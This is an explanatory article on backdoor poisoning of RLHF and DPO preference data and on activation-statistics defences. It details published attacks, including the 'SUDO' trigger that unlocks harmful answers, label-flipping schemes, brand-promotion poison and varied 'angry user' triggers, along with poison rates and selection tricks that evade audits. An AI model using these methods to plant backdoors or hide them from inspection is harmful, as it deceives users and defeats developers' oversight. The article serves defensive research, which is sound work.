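# Can internal inspection detect poisoned preference data in models trained with human feedback?

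## What is a poisoned preference signal, and where could it leave a trace?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Annotators read a prompt with two answers and mark the better one, and the developer uses many thousands of these marks to train the model towards the kind of answer people choose. This step is much of the reason chat assistants are helpful and refuse dangerous requests. The marks often come from anonymous crowd workers or public datasets, and anyone who can tamper with some of them has a way to change the model.

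One proposed defence is to look for signs of tampering in the numbers the network computes internally as it processes a text. Whether this can work depends on what the poison is, how it gets from an annotator's click into the finished model, and what the defender has access to at each stage.

### The life of one preference pair

In a harmless example, a soft-drink firm wants an assistant to praise its cola whenever somebody mentions a picnic. The prompt is "What should I bring to a picnic?" One answer lists sandwiches, fruit and water. The other gives the same list and adds that no picnic is complete without the firm's cola. Most honest annotators would choose the plain list, but an annotator colluding with the firm chooses the answer that advertises the cola. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer make up a preference pair.

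NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses the term data poisoning for attacks in which an adversary inserts or modifies part of the training data. The cola campaign is also a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when the input meets a condition set by the attacker. This condition is called the trigger, and here it is the word "picnic". Poisoning does not require a trigger. *RLHFPoison* (2023) describes an attack that reverses selected marks so that a model writes longer answers to every prompt, as well as a variant that needs a trigger.

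The poison rate is the share of the training data that the attacker altered or added, so 200 doctored pairs in a set of 10,000 make 2%. Published rates depend on which examples are in the denominator. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added 3,500 pairs to a public dataset of 349,000, a rate of 1%. But they also used 2,000 of their doctored answers in an earlier training stage that had only one answer per prompt, where the rate was 5.1%. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the rate for that earlier stage as a share of the refusal examples alone. Their 2% is 90 examples in a set of 24,500, which is less than 0.4%.

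A developer can't find poisoned pairs simply by looking for odd judgements, because honest people disagree too much. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual judgements behind two datasets. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in about 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, even excluding pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. Over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or a vague prompt. If an attacker doctored 2% of such a dataset, honest disagreements would outnumber the poisoned pairs by at least twelve to one.

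Removing inconsistent annotators can also change the results. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) filtered out the most inconsistent ones, and the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. There are also no known correct preferences to check the labels against. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that even manual screening cannot reliably identify poisoned labels, since each may just express an unusual taste.

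After annotation, the developer trains a reward model, a network that gives any answer a numerical score and so stands in for the annotators. It usually starts as a copy of the language model with one extra layer, which turns the last internal numbers into a single score. The link between scores and human choices is the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt $x$ and answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ is

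$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. With $y_c$ for the chosen answer and $y_r$ for the rejected one, this means minimising the average over all pairs of

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

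Suppose the reward model currently scores the plain list 2 and the advertisement 1, which gives the plain list a 73% chance of winning. An honest mark produces a loss of 0.31, and the accomplice's mark produces a loss of 1.31. The pull on the gap between the two scores equals one minus the probability the model assigns to the recorded choice, which is 0.27 for the honest mark and 0.73 for the false one. In this example, a mark that contradicts the model pulls nearly three times as hard as one that agrees with it, at least until the model has fitted it.

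Only the difference between the two answers' scores matters, so adding ten points to both changes nothing, and a high score is not suspicious in itself. The attacker wants a trigger in the prompt to reverse the ranking. Rando and Tramèr (2023) write this goal as two inequalities in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*: the answer that honest people prefer scores higher without the trigger, and the other answer scores higher with it. A reward model that has learned this still ranks pairs without the trigger correctly, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't detect the poisoning.

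Next comes reinforcement learning. The policy, which is the language model that users will eventually talk to, writes answers to a stream of prompts, and the reward model scores them. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), and the goal is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

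The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty for differing from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model before this stage. KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much two probability distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Whoever poisoned the preference data has no direct control over the reinforcement learning stage. The poisoned prompts may be reused, but the policy writes the answers and the reward model scores them. The poisoned reward can therefore reinforce the target behaviour, such as praising the cola in an answer about a picnic, only if the policy sometimes produces it unprompted by the attacker. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about image generators, and adds that once the behaviour appears, every round of training rewards it again. Poisoning that succeeds in the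 reward model can thus fail to reach the policy, or reach it amplified.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves the reward model out. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the objective above, whose best policy has a known form: the reference policy's probability for an answer, multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and divided by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

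$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, since it runs over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

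Each pair now raises the probability of its chosen answer relative to its rejected one, without any sampling. The dataset supplies the cola advertisement, so the policy does not have to generate it first.

Only the policy runs at deployment. A user who asks about a picnic gets the advertisement. Ordinary users set off the backdoor without knowing it if the trigger is a common word, but if it is a secret code word, the attacker has to get it into the prompt.

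### Who can tamper, and with what

The weakest attacker only changes labels. In Wu and colleagues' setting, the attacker can reverse a limited number of labels through fake accounts, malware or bribed annotators, but cannot change the answers. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies the same attacker against a fixed dataset that feeds straight into DPO. This would constrain the cola firm, which would need pairs that already contain both a picnic and some praise for its drink. Rando and Tramèr imagine an annotator with slightly more freedom, who also writes the prompts and can put a trigger in them, while a model still writes both answers.

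An attacker who contributes whole pairs writes everything in them, uploads them to a public dataset and hopes that somebody trains on it. The attacker can make the advertisement as fluent as they like, and can even leave the labeling to honest annotators. If a good picnic list that mentions the cola is paired with a rambling one that does not, most annotators will choose the good list on its merits. Researchers call such an example clean-label poison. Its label is the one an honest annotator would give, so auditing labels does not expose it. Duan and colleagues built a version for images. They slightly changed the pixels of an attractive picture so that people saw nothing odd, but a network's internal representation of it moved close to that of the concept they wanted to promote. The attack therefore manipulates the same numbers that an internal inspection would read.

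The strongest attacker controls the training run or supplies the model. NIST distinguishes control of the model's parameters from control of the training code, and includes suppliers who insert malicious code into models they distribute. Such an attack is a realistic possibility for anyone who builds on downloaded models. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) counted more than 3,000 modified versions of one model, Llama-2 7B, on Hugging Face in July 2025. A supplier can train for as long as it likes and on any objective, including one that makes the internals look ordinary, and the person who downloads the model may never see any of the preference pairs.

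More than one of these attackers can also poison the same model. Sanderson and colleagues consider adversaries who poison different training stages without knowing about each other, and warn that checking one stage at a time can understate the danger.

### What there is to inspect

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Activations change with every input, unlike the weights, which are parameters learned in training and fixed afterward. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has 32 layers and produces 4,096 numbers per token in each layer, so an answer of a hundred tokens yields about 13 million activations. Anyone inspecting them has to choose which layers and tokens to read and how to summarize the numbers.

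If a reward model ranks the advertisement higher only when the prompt mentions a picnic, something in its activations must differ between picnic prompts and the rest. A clean model's activations also differ, since any network that handles English well represents picnics somehow. Inspection succeeds only if the poison makes the difference unusual enough to distinguish from all the harmless ones.

A defender may be looking at any of three objects, and holds different things in each case.

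| Object | What the defender holds | What the defender wants to know | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference data, as a network represents it | All the pairs and labels, and a network to run them through | Which pairs to remove | A sample known to be clean |
| Reward model | Its weights, and often its training pairs | Whether its scores reverse under some condition | The trigger, and a clean reward model for comparison |
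| Finished policy | Its weights, and sometimes those of the model it started from | Whether it has a backdoor, or whether a given prompt is setting one off | The training data and the trigger |

Some experiments rely on a clean reference model, which may not be available in practice. Sanderson and colleagues had added the poison themselves, so they could train a reward model without it and use that model to score their poisoned policies' answers. A developer who already had enough preference pairs known to be clean to train on would have much less need of a detector.

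DPO has no separate reward model to inspect. The ratio in the DPO loss gives an implicit reward for any answer, but computing it requires both the policy and its reference model, and the reference for a downloaded policy may be unavailable or unknown. Zhong and Raghunathan assume a defender who does have the original model's weights as well as the modified model's, but none of the data used to modify it. They compare the weights because methods based on activations generally need inputs that resemble the hidden behaviour, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger may have no such inputs.

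A finding about the dataset, the reward model or the policy doesn't settle whether the other two are compromised. Even if the policy is clean, the dataset may still be poisoned and cause harm in the next training run. A poisoned reward model is a reason to distrust the policy, but it doesn't prove that the policy learned the backdoor.

### How to tell whether a detector works

Most detectors give each item a suspicion score and flag everything above a threshold. In the earlier set of 10,000 pairs with 200 poisoned ones, the developer sets the threshold so that it flags 98 of the 9,800 clean pairs, a false positive rate of 1%. If 120 of the poisoned pairs also score above the threshold, the detection rate is 60% at a 1% false positive rate. A reviewer would receive 218 pairs, slightly more than half of them poisoned.

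That last proportion depends heavily on the poison rate. With only 20 poisoned pairs, the same detector would flag 12 of them along with about 100 clean ones, so roughly eight out of nine alarms would be false. The problem is worse for a monitor on a deployed policy, where a false positive rate of 1% on a million innocent prompts a day means 10,000 false alarms a day.

Many papers instead report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. AUROC equals the chance that a random poisoned item scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose two poisoned items score 0.9 and 0.4, and five clean items score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. The poisoned item scores higher in eight of the ten possible comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.8.

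AUROC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but it can mislead for the same reason. A detector that scores every poisoned pair above 90% of the clean pairs but below the other 10% has an AUROC of 0.9, yet it finds no poisoned pairs at a false positive rate of 1%. Most developers would prefer a detector that scores half of the poisoned pairs above every clean pair and ranks the rest randomly among the clean pairs. Its AUROC is only 0.75, but it can find half of the poisoned pairs with no false positives.

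Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) made this point in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* about a related task, telling whether a given example was in a model's training data. One simple method was right 60% of the time on a balanced test, but at a false positive rate of 0.1% it identified no training examples. They recommend reporting the detection rate at a low, fixed false positive rate. The same argument applies to poisoned data, which is rare by design.

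It carries over less easily to tests of whole models. Someone who audits reward models or policies for backdoors needs many clean models to measure a low false positive rate, and these are expensive to train. With twenty clean models, the smallest rate above zero that an auditor can measure is 5%.

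## Which attacks on human feedback have been demonstrated, and how much poison do they need?

Researchers have corrupted a reward model by altering as little as 0.3% of its preference data. In other experiments, poisoning 4% of the data did not give the final policy a backdoor. Much of this gap comes from what the attacker wants the model to do, and from whether success means corrupting the reward model or changing the policy that users talk to.

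### A secret word that unlocks harmful answers

Several later attacks build on one that Rando and Tramèr published in November 2023. The attacker is an annotator who wants to plant a password that makes a safety-trained assistant comply with any dangerous request. The annotator writes a harmful prompt, ends it with "SUDO" (the Unix command that gives a user full control of the computer), and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one.

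They simulated this annotator on the harmlessness part of a public Anthropic dataset, which has about 42,500 conversations. In a random share of these, they added the trigger to the prompt and swapped the chosen and rejected answers. They then trained reward models from the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 models and tested them on about 2,200 new pairs, with and without the trigger. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the safer answer scored higher.

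| Poison rate | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.5% | 74.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| 1% | 74.6 | 42.3 | 75.8 | 42.0 |
| 3% | 74.1 | 38.2 | 76.4 | 29.5 |
| 4% | 74.0 | 30.4 | 76.0 | 31.4 |
| 5% | 74.4 | 28.2 | 77.0 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 74.1 | 27.2 | 75.2 | 28.4 |

With only 212 poisoned conversations (0.5%), both reward models preferred the harmful answer more often than the safe one when the trigger was present. Above 5%, extra poison made little difference. This is consistent with a nearly complete backdoor, since a model that is right 73% of the time would be right 27% of the time if it reversed every judgement. Accuracy without the trigger hardly changed at any poison rate.

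Rando and Tramèr got similar results with six other trigger strings, including a single dollar sign. They found no consistent advantage over random selection in poisoning only the conversations with the largest gap between the harmless and the harmful answer. This worked slightly worse at 0.5% and better at 3%.

Getting the backdoor into the policy was much harder than getting it into the reward model. Policies trained with PPO against the poisoned reward models answered 224 test prompts with and without the trigger, and a clean reward model scored the answers. The backdoor emerged only at a poison rate of 5%, ten times the rate that had reversed the reward model's preferences, and it was stronger at 10%. One test prompt was a question about whether to run over a person blocking the road. With the trigger added, the 13B policy trained on 4% poison replied, "Sorry, what was that?" The one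 trained on 5% replied, "Yes! That's the only way to get them out of the way."

More poison helps the attacker at this stage by making the reward model more confident in its reversed judgements and by putting more triggered prompts into PPO, which gives the policy more chances to produce a harmful answer and be rewarded for it. The second effect depends on the developer reusing the annotators' prompts for PPO, which Rando and Tramèr state as an assumption. A developer who used fresh prompts would presumably be harder to attack.

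The 5% threshold can drop with more training or a narrower target. A second pass through the PPO data produced a weaker backdoor at 3%. An attacker who poisoned only prompts about murder also succeeded at 3%, but that backdoor had limited effect on other harmful topics. PPO also made the backdoor broader once it was established. In models fine-tuned on the same poisoned data without reinforcement learning, the trigger did not generalise to unseen prompts and topics.

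*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes five poisoned Llama-2 7B policies built for a contest to find their triggers. Researchers can also use them to test detectors on this kind of backdoor. Each policy has its own trigger, ranging from readable phrases such as "ILoveAppleJuice" and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" to a jumble of digits and punctuation. A clean reward model gave the policies' answers average scores between 1.9 and 3.3 without a trigger, and between −5.1 and −12.1 with the right one. Random strings also lowered the scores, but the average never fell below −0.5.

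Later papers disagree on whether PPO or DPO produced these five models. For training details, Rando and colleagues refer readers to the 2023 procedure, which trained a separate reward model and then used PPO. The poison rate matters even more for interpreting a detection result. The organisers poisoned 25% of the training data, or about 10,500 of the 42,000 examples, to make sure every backdoor was strong. A detector that works on these models might miss a backdoor planted by poisoning only 5% of the data, and Rando and colleagues list this as an open question.

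### Attacks that change only the labels

The SUDO attacker writes thousands of prompts that end in the same odd word, which would be easy to spot. *RLHFPoison* presents RankPoison, an attack that flips labels without changing any text. Its backdoor version uses an ordinary trigger, a question that begins with "How", and aims to make the model write longer answers. Longer answers would cost customers more, since many companies charge by the token.

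To choose which labels to flip, RankPoison starts with pairs in which annotators rejected the longer answer. It keeps those where a clean reward model scores the two answers similarly, so that flipping the label does little damage to safety training. It then flips the labels of the remaining pairs that differ most in length. The researchers flipped 5% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, and then trained a LLaMA-7B policy with PPO.

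The poisoned policy wrote longer answers than a clean policy did to 70.15% of the "How" questions, and the average length rose from 65 to 81 tokens. But it also wrote longer answers to 54.37% of the other prompts, with the average rising from 62 to 71 tokens, so the trigger only partly controlled the behaviour. The share of harmful answers to prompts without the trigger also rose, from 8.5% to 14.3%. Flipping the same number of labels at random among the suitable pairs gave longer answers to only 45.9% of "How" questions, so most of the effect came from choosing which pairs to flip.

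A version without any trigger produced longer answers to 73.1% of prompts. Another attack, which also poisoned 5% of the labels, raised the frequency of exclamation marks in the model's responses from 1.7% to 76.3%. All of these attacks assume that the attacker can see the whole dataset and choose freely among its labels. A dishonest annotator who sees only their own assignments would have far fewer suitable pairs to poison.

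Wu and colleagues gave a similar attacker the narrower goal of raising or lowering the score of one particular answer. Their simplest method promotes an answer by flipping the labels of pairs whose losing answer most resembles it. To make the task difficult, they targeted the answer that a clean reward model had scored lowest, and they measured success by how many other answers it outscored after the attack. In a LLaMA-7B reward model trained on 30,000 safety comparisons, flipping 0.3% of the labels, or roughly 90, gave a 100% success rate. Demoting the highest-scoring answer worked equally well.

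The effect carried over to the policy. Without the attack, the policy gave a randomly chosen target response less than 1% of the time. With 1% of the labels flipped, it gave that response 93% of the time, and with 5% flipped, 99% of the time.

This is compatible with the finding that a policy needs 5% poison, because the two attacks have very different goals. The SUDO attacker wants the policy to comply with every dangerous request, including requests on topics the poison never covered, while Wu and colleagues promote a single response. Their dataset also made the attack unusually easy. It has a limited set of prompts and responses, with many identical answers, so a few flipped labels can outweigh most of the evidence about the target. When they attacked a recommendation model trained on Amazon reviews, they succeeded only 60–70% of the time at a 1% poisoning rate and needed 5% to reach 100%.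 They also ran the language model experiment only once, because of the computation required, but repeated the others five times.

### Attacks that put a name into the answers

An attacker who can add whole pairs to a public dataset has more control. Baumgärtner and colleagues tried to make a model mention a target, such as Coca Cola, Pfizer or refugees, in a positive or negative light without using a trigger. They compared 24 attacks, one for each combination of six targets, two sentiments and two datasets. For each attack, they used Google's PaLM 2 language model to rewrite good answers so that they mentioned the target but otherwise stayed close to the original.

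The added pairs made up 1% of the larger dataset, a set of Reddit questions and answers, and 4.6% of the smaller one, the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data. Some of the rewritten answers also went into supervised fine-tuning, the earlier training stage, which uses one answer per prompt.

The reward models learned the preference easily. Given an original good answer and its rewritten version, the poisoned reward models scored the rewritten version higher in 80–95% of cases on average, depending on the dataset and sentiment, compared with 14–67% for clean reward models. The training data did not include this comparison; most of the added pairs set a rewritten answer against one that annotators had rejected. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 72%.

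The researchers trained the policy with best-of-N, a simpler method than PPO. An 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 model generated 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model selected the best one, and the researchers fine-tuned the policy on the selected answers. They repeated this three times. They counted an attack as successful if the share of answers that mentioned the target with the intended sentiment kept growing and reached at least 10%. Of the 24 attacks, 18 met this standard.

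Praise was much easier to plant than criticism. In 10 of the 12 attacks that aimed for praise, the final policy praised the target in at least 95% of its answers. A real attacker would want a lower rate, because people would notice a model that brings up the same company whatever they ask. In five of the attacks that aimed for criticism, the share of answers criticizing the target never rose above 3%.

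The failures suggest what an attack on the reward model needs in order to affect the policy. In nearly all the successful attacks, the reward model preferred the rewritten answer at least 82.8% of the time. Every attack succeeded when the policy mentioned the target with the intended sentiment in more than 5.3% of its answers before best-of-N began. Baumgärtner and colleagues infer that an attacker who can poison only the reward model would probably need a target that a clean policy already mentions that often. These thresholds come from one pair of models and may differ for others, but they fit the idea that a reward can only reinforce behaviour that the policy sometimes shows.

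Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *POISONBENCH*, added a trigger to this kind of attack and tested it on 22 models, all trained with DPO. They altered 3% of a preference dataset by adding the trigger, "What do you think?", to the end of each prompt and editing the chosen answer to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. They then measured, in percentage points, how much more often the poisoned model mentioned the target than a clean model did when the trigger was present.

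At this poison rate, the average increase ranged from less than 1 point for Yi-1.5-9B to 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14B. Results also varied widely within a single model. Llama-2 7B mentioned Trump 96 points more often, but Tesla only 4 points more. The poison rate alone is therefore a poor predictor of how strong a backdoor will be.

Bigger models weren't reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average increase was 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 31 at 7 billion, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. In the Llama-2 family, it fell from 67 points at 7 billion to 12 at 13 billion. Without the trigger, nearly all the models stayed within about 2 points of their clean versions, but Llama-2 13B differed by about 7.

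Fu and colleagues also varied the poison rate and found a log-linear relationship between the rate and the effect (a straight line on a logarithmic scale). They conclude that even a small amount of poison can change a model's behaviour dramatically. Rando and Tramèr found something closer to a threshold in their PPO policies, where the backdoor emerged at poison rates between 4% and 5%. The two experiments differ in the training algorithm, the goal and the way the attacker supplies the target behaviour, so it's hard to say which of these explains the different results.

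They also found that the backdoors responded to some triggers that were not in the poisoned data. A defender searching for a trigger may therefore be able to set off a backdoor without finding the attacker's exact phrase, but removing that phrase from users' prompts might not be enough to disable the backdoor.

### Does DPO need less poison than PPO?

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues repeated the secret-word attack on models trained with DPO (*Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, 2024). They poisoned examples from the same Anthropic data by adding a trigger to the prompt and flipping the preference label, then tested Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. They report that the attack requires poisoning only 0.5% of the data with DPO, but at least 4% with PPO.

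The 0.5% figure depends on which pairs the attacker poisons. The researchers first trained a clean model with DPO, then used its implicit reward to find the pairs where it most strongly favoured the chosen answer, and flipped the labels on those pairs. These false labels contradict the clean model most sharply, so they have the largest effect on training. The table compares this method with random selection in Llama-2 7B after five passes through the data. It shows GPT-4's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how harmful the answers were when the trigger was present.

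| Poison rate | Pairs chosen at random | Pairs chosen with a clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

By this measure, poisoning 0.5% of the data with carefully chosen examples did as much harm as poisoning 4% at random. But the effect took time to build up, so after two passes through the data, the model with 0.5% chosen poison was rated only 2.09, barely above the 1.99 for random poison. Attacks also worked better when $\beta$ was low, as expected, because a low $\beta$ weakens the pull towards the reference model.

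The comparison with PPO is weaker than the summary suggests. Pathmanathan and colleagues took the PPO figure from Rando and Tramèr, who poisoned pairs at random and put the threshold at about 5%. With random selection, DPO also needed 4–5%, and Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that it was no more vulnerable than PPO in that case. They showed that an attack on DPO needs much less poisoned data when the pairs are carefully selected. They suspect that PPO's two separate stages protect it from this. Rando and Tramèr's experiments offer some support, since choosing the most harmful conversations gave little benefit, but they used a different selection method, and a better one for PPO may exist.

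Careful selection also requires more access, because the attacker needs the whole dataset and a clean model trained on it. The best pairs for one model may be poor choices for another. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5% of pairs, while Llama-2 shared almost none with either. An attacker who doesn't know which model the developer will train could lose most of the advantage.

Without a trigger, making the model generally harmful took far more poison. Poisoning about 25% of the data with careful selection had about the same effect as poisoning 50% at random, and Pathmanathan and colleagues consider this impractical. Yet RankPoison and the brand attacks needed no trigger and only 1–5% of the data. A likely reason is that nearly all the honest labels in a safety dataset mark harmful answers as worse and so contradict the poison, while few honest labels directly contradict a preference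 for mentioning Coca Cola or adding a few more exclamation marks.

The theory of these attacks is at an early stage. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) describes previous work on them as entirely empirical and gives a general mathematical formulation of the attacker's problem for both RLHF and DPO. For now, estimates of how much poison an attack needs on a real language model come from experiments.

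### A trigger with no fixed wording

In most of the backdoors so far, the attacker picks a particular word or sentence as the trigger. In *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the trigger is any request for help with something violent from an angry user, however the user expresses that anger. The backdoor is meant to make the model give harmful answers to these requests and leave all its other behaviour unchanged.

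To represent anger in general, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write more than 5,000 angry messages about subjects such as work, sport, politics and family, varying in tone, intensity, dialect and style. Three people checked 470 of them and judged about 97% to be angry. The researchers then grouped the messages by meaning, using a language model's embeddings, and took the most central message from each group. They added these messages to violent requests in a small share of the preference data, flipped the labels on those examples, and then trained the policy with supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

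A test on 560 messages kept out of training checked whether the model had learned to respond to anger itself or had memorised the examples. The backdoor generalised to these messages significantly better than backdoors planted with fixed triggers, and the model performed as usual on ordinary prompts.

This is harder to defend against than SUDO because there is no strange string to search for, and a safety dataset already contains many violent requests, some of them presumably angry. An inspector would have to notice that the model treats anger and violence together differently from either one alone.

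### The attacks compared

The rates below are not directly comparable, because the goals, datasets and measures of success differ.

| Attack | What the attacker alters | Poison rate | Model and training | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr, reward model | Adds a trigger word to prompts and flips labels | 0.5% | Llama-2 7B reward model | With the trigger, the safer answer wins 42.5% of the time, down from 73.3% |
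| Rando and Tramèr, policy | The same | 5% | Llama-2 7B and 13B, PPO | The trigger unlocks harmful answers on unseen topics |
| Rando and colleagues, five released models | The same, with a different trigger for each model | 25% | Llama-2 7B, following the 2023 PPO procedure | Average safety score falls from 1.9–3.3 to between −5.1 and −12.1 |
| RankPoison, from *RLHFPoison* | Flips labels only | 5% | LLaMA-7B, PPO | Longer answers to 70.15% of triggered prompts and 54.37% of others |
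| Wu and colleagues, reward model | Flips labels only | 0.3% | LLaMA-7B reward model | 100% success in promoting or demoting one answer |
| Wu and colleagues, policy | Flips labels only | 1% | Policy trained with RLHF | Gives the target response 93% of the time, up from under 1% |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Adds whole pairs, plus answers for supervised fine-tuning | 1% or 4.6% of pairs | FLAN-T5, best-of-N | 18 of 24 attacks succeed |
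| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Adds a trigger to prompts and flips labels | 0.5% if carefully chosen, 4–5% if random | Llama-2 7B, DPO | Harmfulness of about 3.4 out of 5 at 0.5% chosen or 4% random |
| Fu and colleagues | Adds a trigger sentence and edits the chosen answer | 3% | 22 models, DPO | Mentions of the target rise by 1 to 82 points on average |
| Dutta and colleagues | Adds varied angry messages to violent requests and flips labels | A small share | Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | Harmful answers to angry, violent requests, including in new wording |

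All of these results come from researchers who poisoned their own copies of the data and trained the models themselves, not from real attacks on deployed assistants. The experiments also don't measure how hard it would be to get the poison past a company's hiring, quality checks and data filtering. If all annotators contribute equally, a rate of 5% requires one in twenty to be working for the attacker, and Rando and Tramèr themselves call such rates "likely impractical". A rate of 0.5% requires only one in two hundred, and someone who uploads a public dataset may not need any accomplices. A lack of reported incidents would be weak evidence that none had happened, since a good backdoor leaves the model's ordinary test results almost unchanged.

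## How do activation statistics expose poison in a classifier?

A good backdoor barely changes a model's ordinary test results, so in 2018 two research groups looked for its traces in the network's activations. Both worked on classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative for a film review. Later detectors, including some for language models, build on the same ideas.

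### Why poisoned examples stand apart

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) poisoned a classifier of film reviews. They added the signature "travelerthehorse" to the end of positive reviews, labelled them as negative and put them in the training data. The trained network classified positive reviews as negative whenever they ended with the signature.

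This network can label a review "negative" in two ways. In a genuine negative review, it detects words like "dull" and "bad". A poisoned review is full of praise and only the signature predicts its label, so the network can fit it only by giving the signature enough weight to override the praise. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, argue that training strengthens the signal of the trigger (here, the signature) in the activations because the trigger predicts the label so well. The poisoned reviews' activations then share a large component that those of genuine negative reviews lack.

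Chen and colleagues suggest a second reason. A poisoned review still resembles a positive one, and the network must distinguish positive from negative reviews to classify them correctly. The task doesn't similarly require it to learn the differences among genuine negative reviews.

Both groups found the poison harder to detect in the raw inputs than in the activations. Chen and colleagues separated poisoned from clean images of handwritten digits with 58.6% accuracy using the pixels and 99.97% using the activations. Tran and colleagues found the signal in raw images too weak to detect.

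Detecting poison from activation statistics relies on latent separability, the assumption that poisoned and clean examples form distinct groups in activation space. This assumption often holds when the attacker does not try to prevent it, but an attacker who knows the defence can design poison that violates it.

### Activation clustering

Activation clustering, a method from Chen and colleagues, starts with a training set that may be poisoned and needs no examples known to be clean.

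1. Train the classifier on the whole dataset.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output.
3. Sort the examples by class, and treat each class separately from here on.
4. Compress each example's activations to ten numbers, because distances become less informative when there are thousands of dimensions. The authors used independent component analysis, which looks for coordinates that are as statistically independent as possible.
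5. Split the class into two groups with k-means. This algorithm places two centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.

K-means returns two groups whether or not there is any poison, so the defender still has to decide whether either group is poisoned. The most reliable test in the original experiments was to train a new classifier without the suspicious group and use it to classify that group. The new classifier should give clean examples mostly the same labels they already have, but it should assign poisoned examples to their original class because it never learned the trigger. For one class of poisoned digits, it assigned 98% of the excluded images to their original class and none to their labeled class.

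Retraining takes a lot of computation, so the paper also tests two shortcuts. The first compares the sizes of the two groups, since a minority of poisoned examples should produce one small group. The second is the silhouette score, which measures how much closer points lie to their own group than to the other one. A high score means that the class does consist of two groups.

The detection results were close to perfect. On MNIST, the dataset of handwritten digits, with 10% poison, the method reached an F1 score of 99.96%. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of flagged examples that really are poisoned, with recall $R$, another name for the detection rate:

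$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Accuracy and F1 were both 100% on photographs of traffic signs and on the film reviews. Among the reviews labelled negative, the smaller group contained 479 examples, and its most typical words included the signature along with "good" and "fun". The method also worked on naturally varied classes. F1 was still 99.68% when the digits 7, 8 and 9 were merged into one class and poisoned with images of 4, 5 and 6.

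The shortcuts were less dependable than these figures suggest. One clean class of digits split 30/70. A class of traffic signs with 30% poison split 29/71, and its silhouette score was 0.09 both with and without the poison. Only retraining distinguished the poisoned and clean versions of that class with any confidence. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026) adds a guard against k-means producing a false minority group in every clean class, but acknowledges that some false positives on clean data remain.

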